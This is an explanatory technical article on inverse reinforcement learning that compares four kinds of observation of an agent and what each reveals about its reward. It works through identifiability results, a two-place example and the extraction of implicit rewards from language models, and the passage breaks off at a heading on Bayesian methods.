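# What an observer can see of an agent in inverse reinforcement learning: four kinds of observation and what each reveals about the reward

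## The inference problem and the four kinds of observation

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour, or from some trace of that behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, with higher numbers for situations where the agent gains more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

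Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) restates it roughly as finding the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Researchers have since used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes, to teach a helicopter difficult manoeuvres from a human pilot's flights, and to keep robots from bumping into pedestrians, among other uses listed in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018).

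Knowing an agent's reward is more useful than copying its behaviour when circumstances change. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, gives the example of a program that learns to turn right at a particular intersection because the driver it imitates does so. If the city closes the road beyond that intersection, the copied habit no longer works, but someone who knows what the driver values can work out her new route. However, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so the answer to an IRL problem is usually a set of candidate rewards or a probability distribution over them. How far that answer narrows depends on what the observer saw.

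Much of the literature calls the two parties "expert" and "learner". Those words suit a flying lesson, but "agent" and "observer" are safer because they also suit a commuter who doesn't know anyone is watching.

### How the agent acts and how the observer reasons

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s)$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$. The discount factor multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. For a commuter, the states might be junctions and the actions the roads out of each junction. In the standard problem, the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward function.

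A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A path (many papers say "trajectory") is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as one trip to work. The value $V(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent first takes action $a$.

A strictly optimal agent always takes an action of highest value. Such an agent leaves an observer little to go on, because it typically uses a single action in each state and gives no sign of how narrowly that action beat the others. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work instead with an agent that gets a bonus for choosing at random. At every step it collects, on top of the reward, $\lambda$ times the entropy of its own choice,

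$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s),$$

which is zero when the agent always does the same thing in that state and largest when it picks all actions equally often. The best policy for this combined objective is

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $V$ and $Q$ now include the bonuses still to come. This is a soft-optimal agent: it takes better actions more often, but it takes every action sometimes. The number $\lambda$ is its temperature. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 the agent becomes strictly optimal, and as $\lambda$ grows its choices flatten out towards a coin toss.

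The likelihood of a reward function is the probability that an agent with that reward would have produced the observations. The prior is the probability the observer assigns to the reward function before seeing the observations, and the posterior is the probability the observer should assign after seeing them. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. Some methods report the whole posterior, and others report only a single best estimate.

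### Four kinds of observation

To compute a likelihood, the observer has to decide what counts as an observation, and methods that share the name inverse reinforcement learning differ on this. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from summary data*, found four settings in the earlier literature. Their example of a commuter, Alice, makes the four easier to explain. She can take any reasonable route to work, and her tastes in scenery influence which one she takes.

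1. The observer knows the policy, $\pi(a|s)$ for every state, and so knows how the agent would behave in any situation. For Alice this would be her complete rule for choosing roads, including what she would do at junctions where she never ends up.

2. The observer sees states and actions without error. This corresponds to a log of Alice's trips, with every junction and every turn, for the days on which somebody kept the log.

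3. The observer knows the feature expectations of the paths. A feature function $\phi(s)$ describes each state by a list of numbers, for instance 1 or 0 for woods and 1 or 0 for water. The feature expectations are the discounted sums of these numbers, averaged over $N$ paths of lengths $T_1, \dots, T_N$. With $m_i$ for the sum along path $i$, whose states are $s^i_0, s^i_1$ and so on,

$$m_i = \phi(s^i_0) + \gamma\,\phi(s^i_1) + \dots + \gamma^{T_i}\,\phi(s^i_{T_i}), \qquad \hat\mu = \frac{m_1 + \dots + m_N}{N}.$$

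   For Alice they amount to her average exposure to each kind of scenery, with no individual trip on record.

4. The observer has a probability distribution $u_t = P(s_t)$ over the states at each time step, in place of the state itself. Think of a blurred position signal from Alice's phone, which at ten past eight puts her on the lake road with probability 0.7 and on the street parallel to it with probability 0.3.

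Kangasrääsiö and Kaski estimate that the second setting is probably the most common. They cite more than a dozen works for it, compared with one for a known policy, four for feature expectations and two for probabilistic states. Some papers cover more than one setting. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell present two algorithms for an observer who knows the entire policy and a third for what they call the more realistic case, a finite set of paths, so their work is listed under both settings. The earliest source for feature expectations is *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), in which Abbeel and Ng take the agent's reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The earliest for probabilistic states is *Activity Forecasting* (2012), in which Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues wanted to predict what people would do next from noisy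 video.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, both at Aalto University in Finland, posted a preprint in 2017, and the journal *Machine Learning* published the paper in June 2018. They were proposing a new method, and their taxonomy came from showing what the existing ones required. Their example is again Alice's commute. The observer knows only how long it takes and wants to infer something about her taste in scenery. People often make such guesses, but none of the existing methods applied, because a duration is neither a policy nor a path, and it supplies no feature expectations and no distribution over her position. Their method allows any record, provided that the observer knows the summary function $\sigma$, the rule that turns a true path into what he records.

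Observations are often this limited in practice. In a September 2018 talk, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski described their larger aim as accurate models of human decision-making, but complete records of people's behavior are rarely available. In one of their examples, recording a computer user's clicks is far easier than tracking her eyes. A third party may also own the sensors and refuse to change them.

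Because of its origin, the list sorts methods by the format of their input, which does not by itself determine how much an observer can learn about the reward. The entries also differ in kind. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski correctly call feature expectations and probabilistic observations incomplete versions of the actual paths. A policy, however, contains more than any finite set of paths, because it also covers situations that those paths never reached. Arora and Doshi note that acquiring the complete policy is usually infeasible, whereas recorded behaviour is comparatively easy to obtain. The known policy is best treated as a limiting case, useful for finding out what would remain uncertain even with unlimited data.

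### What the agent sees and what the observer sees

All four settings concern the observer's view of the agent, which is separate from the agent's view of its own world. The two are easy to confuse because the literature uses "partial observability" for both. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), for instance, treats them under one heading.

Suppose a traffic jam has formed behind a hill and Alice, who cannot see it, drives into it. An observer with a view from above sees her path perfectly. If he assumes that she saw the jam too, he will wrongly conclude that she doesn't mind jams, or even likes them. The standard remedy is to replace the MDP with a partially observable one (a POMDP), in which the agent receives only hints about the state and acts on its belief, a probability distribution over possible states. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*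 (Choi and Kim, 2011) develops IRL algorithms for such agents. Russell's original statement of the problem already allowed for them, since it lists the agent's sensory inputs separately from its behaviour.

In the reverse case, Alice knows exactly where she is, and the observer has only the blurred phone signal. Shahryari and Doshi (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations*, consider an observer who wants to slip through a perimeter guarded by a patrol robot. He can see only part of its route and has to estimate its position and actions on the rest from the sound it makes. The robot's own sensors are not part of the problem. In *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise* (2021), the observer is a robot that has to learn to sort onions while objects block its view and its perception is error-prone.

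A belief in a POMDP is easy to confuse with $u_t$ in the fourth setting because both are probability distributions over states. The agent acts on its belief, so the belief helps explain its choices, whereas $u_t$ belongs to the observer and has no influence on the agent. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski distinguish the two, placing a POMDP agent in their second setting when the observer can read its beliefs and actions without error, however little the agent itself can see.

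### The two-place example

A world with two places, A and B, is enough to compare the four settings numerically. In each place the agent can stay or move, and both actions always succeed. At every step the agent collects the reward of its current place and then picks an action. The difference in reward is $\Delta = R(B) - R(A)$.

From either place, one action leads to A and the other leads to B. (At A the agent gets to B by moving, at B by staying.) An action that leads to B has $Q = R(s) + \gamma V(B)$, and an action that leads to A has $Q = R(s) + \gamma V(A)$. Putting both into the formula for the value of a soft-optimal agent gives

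$$V(s) = R(s) + \lambda \ln\left(e^{\gamma V(A)/\lambda} + e^{\gamma V(B)/\lambda}\right).$$

The logarithm is the same number whether $s$ is A or B. Subtracting one value from the other therefore removes it and leaves $V(B) - V(A) = R(B) - R(A) = \Delta$. The probability $p$ that the agent ends its next step at B follows from the formula for the policy, where $R(s)$ appears in every term and cancels:

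$$p = \frac{e^{\gamma V(B)/\lambda}}{e^{\gamma V(A)/\lambda} + e^{\gamma V(B)/\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\Delta/\lambda}}.$$

This holds whichever place the agent starts from. Only the difference $\Delta$ matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards would change nothing.

Suppose $\gamma = 1/2$, $\lambda = 1$, and the reward is 0 at A and $2\ln 3 \approx 2.197$ at B. Then $\gamma\Delta/\lambda = \ln 3$ and $p = 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4$. The values are $V(A) = \ln 16$ and $V(B) = \ln 144$. We can check them by substituting them into the value formula. Because $\gamma = 1/2$, the bracket becomes $\sqrt{16} + \sqrt{144} = 4 + 12 = 16$, which gives $V(A) = \ln 16$ and $V(B) = 2\ln 3 + \ln 16 = \ln(9 \cdot 16) = \ln 144$.

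The value $\ln 16 \approx 2.773$ at A consists of about 1.648 in expected reward and about 1.125 in entropy bonus. A strictly optimal agent, which goes to B and stays there, would have an expected reward of 2.197 from the same start. The soft-optimal agent's expected reward is a quarter lower because it chooses randomly. With a temperature of $1/2$ instead of 1, it would end 90% of its steps at B, and with a temperature of 2, only about 63%.

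Ramachandran and Amir's agent also chooses with probability proportional to an exponential of $Q$, but their $Q$ is the value under strictly optimal play and contains no bonus. In the two-place world this gives the same $p$, because a strictly optimal agent's values at B and A also differ by exactly $\Delta$. In larger environments the two rules can give different probabilities.

In the simplest case, the observer considers only two hypotheses, $\Delta = 2\ln 3$ and $\Delta = 0$, and gives each a prior of one half. He sees the agent end a single step at B. The likelihoods, computed from $p$, are 3/4 and 1/2, so the posterior of the first hypothesis is $0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6$.

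That calculation assumes that the agent really was at B. The agent's choices are random, but randomness of that sort carries information, since it is the 3-to-1 split that betrays the size of $\Delta$. Error in the observer's view is chance of a different origin. (The environment can add a third source. In the grid worlds of Kangasrääsiö and Kaski one action in twenty failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The two-place world has nothing of the kind.)

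An observer may not be able to tell from the record alone whether its randomness came from the agent's choices or from the sensor. Suppose two observers each record the agent's place after every step. The first has perfect sight and watches the soft-optimal agent, so he records B with probability 3/4, independently each time. The second watches a strictly optimal agent, which goes to B at once and never leaves, through a sensor that reports the wrong place one time in four. He also records B with probability 3/4, independently each time, so no amount of further data will distinguish the two records. Yet the first observer can recover $\Delta = 2\ln 3$ if he knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, while the second can conclude only that $\Delta$ is not negative.

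## When the whole policy is known

In the first setting, the observer knows $\pi(a|s)$ for every state, including states the agent never enters, so there is no sampling error. If the observer still cannot tell two rewards apart, the ambiguity comes from the inference problem itself. If the agent is soft-optimal, the observer also knows its temperature.

### A strictly optimal agent

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy strictly optimal. Number the states from 1 to $n$ and write the reward as a column $R$ of $n$ numbers. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the $n \times n$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that $a$ takes the agent from state $i$ to state $j$. Every row of $P_a$ adds up to 1. The names of the actions are arbitrary, so we can rename them state by state until $a_1$ is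 the agent's choice everywhere. The values then satisfy

$$V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because $\gamma < 1$. It equals $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the discounted number of times that an agent starting in state $i$ will be in state $j$. Multiplying by $R$ converts those visits into value.

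The policy is optimal if and only if the agent can never gain by taking some other action $a$ once and then going back to $a_1$. It collects the reward of its current state whatever it does, so only the expected value of the next state matters, and the requirement is $P_{a_1}V \ge P_a V$ in every row. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

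Fischer, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a student report from Darmstadt, gives this as the test for $a_1$ being the only optimal policy, but the condition allows ties, and uniqueness would need a strict inequality in every row. The reward $R = 0$ always satisfies the condition, because it makes the left side zero whatever the matrices are, so the observer can never rule out that the agent has no preferences. Any other constant reward also satisfies it, because all states then have the same value. If some $R$ satisfies the condition, so does every positive multiple of $R$, so the observer can never learn the scale of the reward.

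For an agent in the two-place world that always heads for B, $a_1$ is "go to B" and the only alternative, $a_2$, is "go to A". With A listed first and $\gamma = 1/2$,

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values are $V(A) = R(A) + R(B)$ and $V(B) = 2R(B)$. Both rows of the condition reduce to $V(B) - V(A) \ge 0$, which means $R(B) \ge R(A)$. An observer who knows the entire policy therefore can't distinguish $\Delta = 2\ln 3$ from a $\Delta$ of one millionth or one million.

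Leaving ties aside, a strictly optimal agent in this world can have only four policies, because it has two actions in each of two places. Seeing the whole table therefore gives the observer at most two bits of information, which is not enough to determine a real number.

The reward is even harder to identify if it may depend on the action as well as the state. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that give some positive amount for the observed action in each state and nothing for any other action. They allow any positive amount in each state, which is slightly too general. If the agent received 100 for leaving A and 1 for staying at B, it would do better to go back to A and leave again. But if the amount is the same in every state, such a reward reproduces any deterministic policy, because it only records which action the policy takes in each state.

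### Choosing among the rewards that fit

To arrive at a single reward, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. Their linear programme looks for the $R$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \ne a_1} \left[(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R\right]_i \; - \; \kappa \sum_{i=1}^{n} |R_i|,$$

subject to the condition above and to a bound $|R_i| \le R_{\max}$ in every state. (Most texts write $\lambda$ for $\kappa$, but $\lambda$ is already the temperature here.) The first sum is the margin. It measures, state by state, how much more value the agent can expect from its next state after $a_1$ than after the second-best action. The second sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the reward to zero in as many states as possible. Doubling $R$ doubles the margin, so without the bound the programme might have no maximum. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) present the bound as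 a repair for this problem, and the penalty as something one may want.

When $\kappa$ is above a certain threshold, the best choice is $R = 0$. Fischer suggests setting $\kappa$ just below that threshold, which yields the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere.

It is instructive to run this programme on the two-place world. Both rows of the condition equal $R(B) - R(A)$, so the quantity to maximize is

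$$2\,(R(B) - R(A)) - \kappa\,(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).$$

The solution is $R(B) = R_{\max}$ and $R(A) = -R_{\max}$ for any $\kappa$ below 2, and both rewards are zero for any $\kappa$ above 2. The estimate of $\Delta$ is therefore either $2R_{\max}$ or 0, and the calculation does not use the true value of about 2.197.

Suppose someone now puts a toll of 3 on the road from A to B. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a strictly optimal agent at A gains exactly $\Delta$ in discounted reward by moving to B for good, so the real agent would refuse to pay. An analyst who had set $R_{\max} = 1$ would predict this correctly, and one who had set $R_{\max} = 10$ would wrongly predict that the agent pays, but both predictions come from the choice of $R_{\max}$ rather than from observing the agent.

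The analyst chooses the margin as a tie-breaker, and it provides no evidence about the reward. Ng and Russell acknowledged this by calling their criteria heuristics. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, adds that they expected other useful heuristics to exist.

The programme was tested on a 5×5 grid. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a later reimplementation by Shaz-5, describes an agent that starts in the lower-left square and heads for the upper-right one, where the episode ends. The agent can move in the four compass directions, but each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction instead. The Gradient shows that the estimated reward became simpler as the penalty grew. Only one square carried a reward, which is exactly the kind of reward the sparsity penalty favours. An agent that mildly liked eight or nine squares would have been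 a harder case.

Ng and Russell's second algorithm handles environments with too many states to list. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features, with weights between −1 and 1, and checks the condition only on a finite sample of states. Often no nonzero reward of this form satisfies the condition exactly, so the algorithm allows violations but counts them double in the objective. The factor of two is again a heuristic choice.

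### A soft-optimal agent

A soft-optimal agent reveals much more. Taking logarithms in the formula for its policy gives $\lambda \ln \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so the observer can calculate exactly how much better one action is than another in the same state. But he can't tell how much of each $Q$ is immediate reward and how much is the value of the state the action leads to.

The first theorem of Cao and colleagues makes this precise. Write $f(s,a)$ for a reward that may depend on the action. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any discount factor below 1, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then

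$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, v(s')$$

is a reward for which $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy and $v$ is the value function. Every reward that produces $\pi$ has this form.

The last claim is a rearrangement. Since $Q(s,a)$ is $f(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, any reward that produces $\pi$ satisfies the formula with its own value function in place of $v$. The other direction takes more work. Pick any $v$, define $f$ by the formula, and let $V$ be the actual value function for this $f$. Substituting $f$ into the formula for the value and writing $g = (V - v)/\lambda$ for the discrepancy gives

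$$e^{g(s)} = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \exp\Big(\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, g(s')\Big).$$

At the state where $g$ is largest, the right side is an average of terms that are each at most $e^{\gamma \max g}$, so $\max g \le \gamma \max g$. Because $\gamma < 1$, it follows that $\max g \le 0$. The same argument at the state where $g$ is smallest gives $\min g \ge 0$. So $g$ is zero everywhere, $V$ equals $v$, and the formula for the policy returns $\pi$.

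Counting parameters gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one value $v(s)$ per state.

In the two-place example, choosing $v(A) = \ln 16$ and $v(B) = \ln 144$ recovers the true reward. For the action "go to B" at A, the formula gives $\ln\frac{3}{4} + \ln 16 - \frac{1}{2}\ln 144 = \ln 1 = 0$. The simplest choice, $v = 0$, gives $f = \ln \pi$, which is a reward of $\ln\frac{3}{4} \approx -0.288$ for going to B and $\ln\frac{1}{4} \approx -1.386$ for going to A, from either place. This reward favors the act of going to B but gives the agent nothing for being there. Both rewards give $p = 3/4$.

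The two come apart when something changes. The table shows how often each agent picks the action that originally led to B.

| Situation | True reward | $f = \ln \pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both actions at A now leave the agent at A: choice at A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Same change: choice at B | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Original world, discount factor 1/4 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Original world, last choice before a known end | 0.50 | 0.75 |

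In the second row, moving has become pointless, so an agent with the true reward is indifferent, but the agent with $f = \ln\pi$ still chooses "move" three times in four. In the third row, place A has become a trap, so an agent that cares about being at B leaves B less often, while the other agent behaves as before.

The last term of the formula causes this. It adjusts the reward for an action in advance to account for the value of the state the action leads to, using the original transition probabilities. In the original environment, this adjustment cancels against the value itself. If the transition probabilities change, the reward still includes the adjustment for the states the action used to lead to.

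Cao and colleagues demonstrated the ambiguity on a randomly generated environment with ten states and five actions. They gave a numerical optimizer the exact policy for $\gamma = 0.95$ and ran it from six random starting points to find a reward and a value function that matched the policy. The rewards it found reproduced the policy to within roughly one part in ten thousand but differed from the true reward.

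### What removes the ambiguity

One remedy is to know that the reward depends on the state only. The formula must then give the same number for every action in a state, and that restricts $v$. At A in the example, this requires

$$\ln\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}v(B) = \ln\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2}v(A),$$

so $v(B) - v(A) = 2\ln 3$. For a fixed action, the formula's values at B and A differ by exactly $v(B) - v(A)$, which is therefore $\Delta$. The observer has recovered $\Delta = 2 \ln 3$ exactly, and only the common constant remains unknown.

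The policy can contradict this assumption. If the agent had headed for B with probability 3/4 from A and 9/10 from B, its choices at A and B would have implied different values of $v(B) - v(A)$, and no reward on states alone would have fitted. Larger environments usually have many more such equations than unknowns, so an arbitrary policy will rarely satisfy them all.

Identifiability also depends on the environment. The reward on states is identifiable up to a constant only if, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the choice of action changes the function's expected value at the next step. Cao and colleagues turn this into a simpler test for deterministic environments. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and chains of these links must connect all the states. The two-place world passes this test, since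 A leads to both A and B.

A commuter's world may fail the test. Suppose every choice Alice makes at home takes her to one of several workplaces, and every choice she makes at work takes her to one of several homes. Add $c$ to the reward of each home and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward of each workplace. After discounting, the two changes cancel over every round trip from home, so none of her choices change. An observer who knows her complete policy can learn which home and which workplace she prefers, but not whether she prefers being at home to being at work.

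A deadline can help the observer identify the reward even when the reward may depend on the action. If the agent earns nothing after the last step, its preferences between actions at that step reflect only immediate reward. Its preferences one step earlier also reflect the value of the next state. In the two-place world, these two choices are enough. Cao and colleagues prove a general version, extending earlier work by Kim and colleagues. Their result requires that the reward stay the same over time, that the observer know any final reward, and that the agent's possible paths be varied enough. The observer also needs the policy for each number of remaining steps, which is a larger table than before.

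The second theorem of Cao and colleagues uses two policies that serve the same reward under different discount factors or in different environments. In the two-place world, let a second agent have the true reward and a discount factor of 1/4. It heads for B with probability 0.634, which is odds of $\sqrt{3}$ to 1. Write $d$ for $v(B) - v(A)$. Neither agent's probabilities depend on where it starts, so by the formula $d$ is also the difference in reward between B and A for a fixed action, and it must be the same for both agents. Within either place, the extra reward for choosing "go to B" over "go to A" is

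$$\ln 3 - \tfrac{1}{2}d \quad\text{(first agent)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3 - \tfrac{1}{4}d \quad\text{(second agent)}.$$

Setting these equal gives $d = 2 \ln 3$ and an extra reward of zero. The observer learns the size of $\Delta$ and confirms that the agents don't care about the action itself, which he had to assume before. When Cao and colleagues added a policy for $\gamma = 0.25$ to their ten-state experiment, the optimizer recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than with one policy.

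The theorem applies only if the two situations differ enough. The original condition covers all pairs of functions on the states, which makes it awkward to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent calculation. Each action $a$ gives a block with the matrices $I - \gamma_1 P^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 P^2_a$ side by side, where the superscripts mark the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stack of these blocks for all actions has rank $2n - 1$. The rank is 3, as required, in the two-place world with discount factors 1/2 and 1/4, and also when the original world is paired with the one where A is a trap.

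The same test extends to three or more agents. If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test reduces to the condition under which a single policy identifies a reward on states. A second discount factor would therefore not help in the example of Alice's homes and workplaces.

Rolland and colleagues show that some parts of the reward cannot be identified from any number of agents when the environment contains a variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather or a stock market. Alice's routes can reveal that she prefers the lake road when the sun shines, but not how much she likes sunshine itself, because she cannot affect the weather. Adding a bonus for sunny days to her reward would leave her policy unchanged in every city.

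A reward that can be identified in principle may still be hard to recover in practice. With discount factors of 0.50 and 0.49, the two agents in the example head for B with probabilities 0.750 and 0.746. An observer with exact policies can still solve for $\Delta$, but a small error in either probability would make the answer badly wrong. The rank test is also sensitive to small errors when the transition probabilities are estimated, and Rolland and colleagues give a modified test for that case. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes identification easier, provided the true reward has that form.

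An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in another environment may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward that fits two agents also yields the right policy in a third environment.

Varying the environment helps with strictly optimal agents too. Cao and colleagues cite results by Amin, Jiang and Singh in which an observer who can choose the environments recovers a reward on states up to a constant and a scale factor. The observer can't determine the scale because doubling all the rewards doesn't change how a strictly optimal agent behaves.

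### Policies that an observer can read off

An observer who can run a trained neural network can give it any state, including states it would never reach on its own, and read the probability of each action from its output. Nobody can read Alice's policy this way. A language model is one such network. Its state is the text so far, its actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it might write next, and the outcome of each action is certain because the chosen token is added to the text.

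Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that a powerful reward model is already present in any language model trained to predict the next token. Such a network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalizing them. Li and colleagues treat the logits as $Q$-values and obtain the reward

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a|s) + v(s) - v(s'), \qquad v(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_{a} e^{\text{logit}(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

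This is the formula from Cao and colleagues' first theorem, with $\alpha$ as the temperature, $\gamma = 1$ and one particular choice of $v$. (A discount factor of 1 causes no trouble here because responses have a maximum length and the value after the end is zero.)

There is little reason to prefer that $v$, because next-token training doesn't favour one $v$ over another for the same probabilities. Adding the same number to all the logits in one state changes $v(s)$ by that number but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The reward for any single token thus depends on a quantity that the training data don't determine. Li and colleagues correctly prove that the logits solve a standard IRL objective, but infinitely many other functions solve it too. They concede that even full knowledge of the policy would not reveal the true reward.

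They therefore limit their accuracy claim to comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. That claim is well supported. When we add up the rewards along a response, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is $\alpha$ times the log-probability of the whole response plus $v$ of the prompt. Both responses have the same prompt, so $v$ cancels when we compare them. The response with the higher total reward is then, perhaps disappointingly, just the one that the model was more likely to write.

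By the theorem, any policy with positive probabilities has rewards that fit it, even a model trained on random strings, so finding such a reward for a language model is not a discovery about language models. Calling one of these rewards the reward behind the text requires assuming that a soft-optimal agent produced the text, which is an odd assumption to make about people writing on the internet.

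Li and colleagues bound the error in the comparisons by $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in each response and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the log-probability of any token in any context. The error in the comparisons can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when it is below 1. For 1,000 tokens and $\alpha = 1$, that requires $\varepsilon$ to be under 0.002, and any real model's largest error is likely to be much higher.

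Likelihood has worked fairly well as a score. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the method scored 70.2% on average with a 7-billion-parameter model. The best purpose-trained reward model in the comparison scored 70.1%, and the best alternative without extra training scored 64.6%. The method's scores varied widely by subject, from 91.2% on safety questions to 53.2% on code. On the pairs marked hard, it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing.

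Li and colleagues also trained a mathematics model on its own extracted reward, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Maximizing this reward means producing the most probable response, so the gain probably shows that the model's most probable answers are better than its typical ones. Related methods call for caution, because Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that reward models defined implicitly by a language model rely more on superficial cues in the wording than explicit reward models do, and often generalize worse.

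The case for IRL is stronger when a reward really did shape the network. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to maximize a learned reward $R(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, minus $\beta$ times a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for drifting from an earlier model $\pi_0$. If the training reaches its optimum, the new policy is proportional to $\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, and so

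$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + c(x).$$

An observer with both models and the value of $\beta$ could compute the reward of every response up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, though, training stops short of the optimum, and outsiders often lack the earlier model.

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) applied IRL to language models that had undergone such training to make them less toxic. The extracted rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. But a reward can predict most human preferences without being the one the developers used.

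## When states and actions are seen without error

The observer now has a finite set of paths instead of the whole policy, with every state and action recorded correctly. He sees how often the agent took each action in the states it visited, which only approximates the action's probability. Watching for longer improves the approximation, but the agent may never visit some states.

### One factor per step

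Write a path as $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$ and let $\pi_R$ be the policy of an agent with reward $R$. The agent's choice depends only on its current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The probability of the whole path is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{path}\mid R) = P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_R(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Only the factors $\pi_R(a_t|s_t)$ of the likelihood depend on the reward, so the others cancel when the observer compares two rewards. For instance, if every move failed one time in ten, each successful move would multiply the likelihood of every reward by 0.9. The observer still needs the transition probabilities to work out $Q$. If he is unsure of them, he also has to keep their factors, because they are evidence about the environment.

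Taking logarithms and adding up all the paths leaves

$$\ln L(R) = \sum_{s,a} n(s,a)\,\ln \pi_R(a|s) + \text{constant},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the agent took action $a$ in state $s$. The observer can forget the order of the steps and keep only a table of counts. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski name this factorization as a benefit of error-free records. With gaps in the record, he would have to add up the probabilities of all the paths that could fill them.

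Suppose the agent in the two-place world ends 12 of 16 steps at B. The likelihood is $p^{12}(1-p)^4$, which is largest at $p = 3/4$. Solving the formula for $p$ gives

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 2\ln 3 \approx 2.197, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\lambda/\gamma}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 1.15.$$

The usual 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 4.46, so sixteen steps barely show that the agent prefers B. With a hundred times as many steps in the same proportion, the standard error is ten times smaller, about 0.12, and the interval runs from 1.97 to 2.42.

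Some randomness in the agent helps the observer. For the same $\Delta$ and sixteen steps, the standard error is about 2.1 at temperature 2, 1.15 at temperature 1 and 0.83 at temperature 1/2. But at temperature 1/10 the agent goes to A only about once in 59,000 steps, so all sixteen steps will almost certainly end at B. The likelihood then keeps rising as $\Delta$ grows and has no maximum. The observer can conclude little more than that $\Delta$ is probably not small.

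### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

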